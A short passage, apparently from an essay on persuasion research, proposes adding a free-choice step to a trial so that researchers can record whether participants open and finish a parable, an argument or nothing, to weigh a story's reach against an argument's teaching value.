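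The trial could also test the advantage that Rahmani and colleagues suspected stories have. After everything else is finished, the researchers could offer each member of the fourth group a choice of the parable, the argument or nothing, with no extra payment, and record which text they open and how much of it they read. If ten times as many people finish the parable as finish the argument, a writer might reasonably choose the parable even if the argument teaches each reader slightly more.
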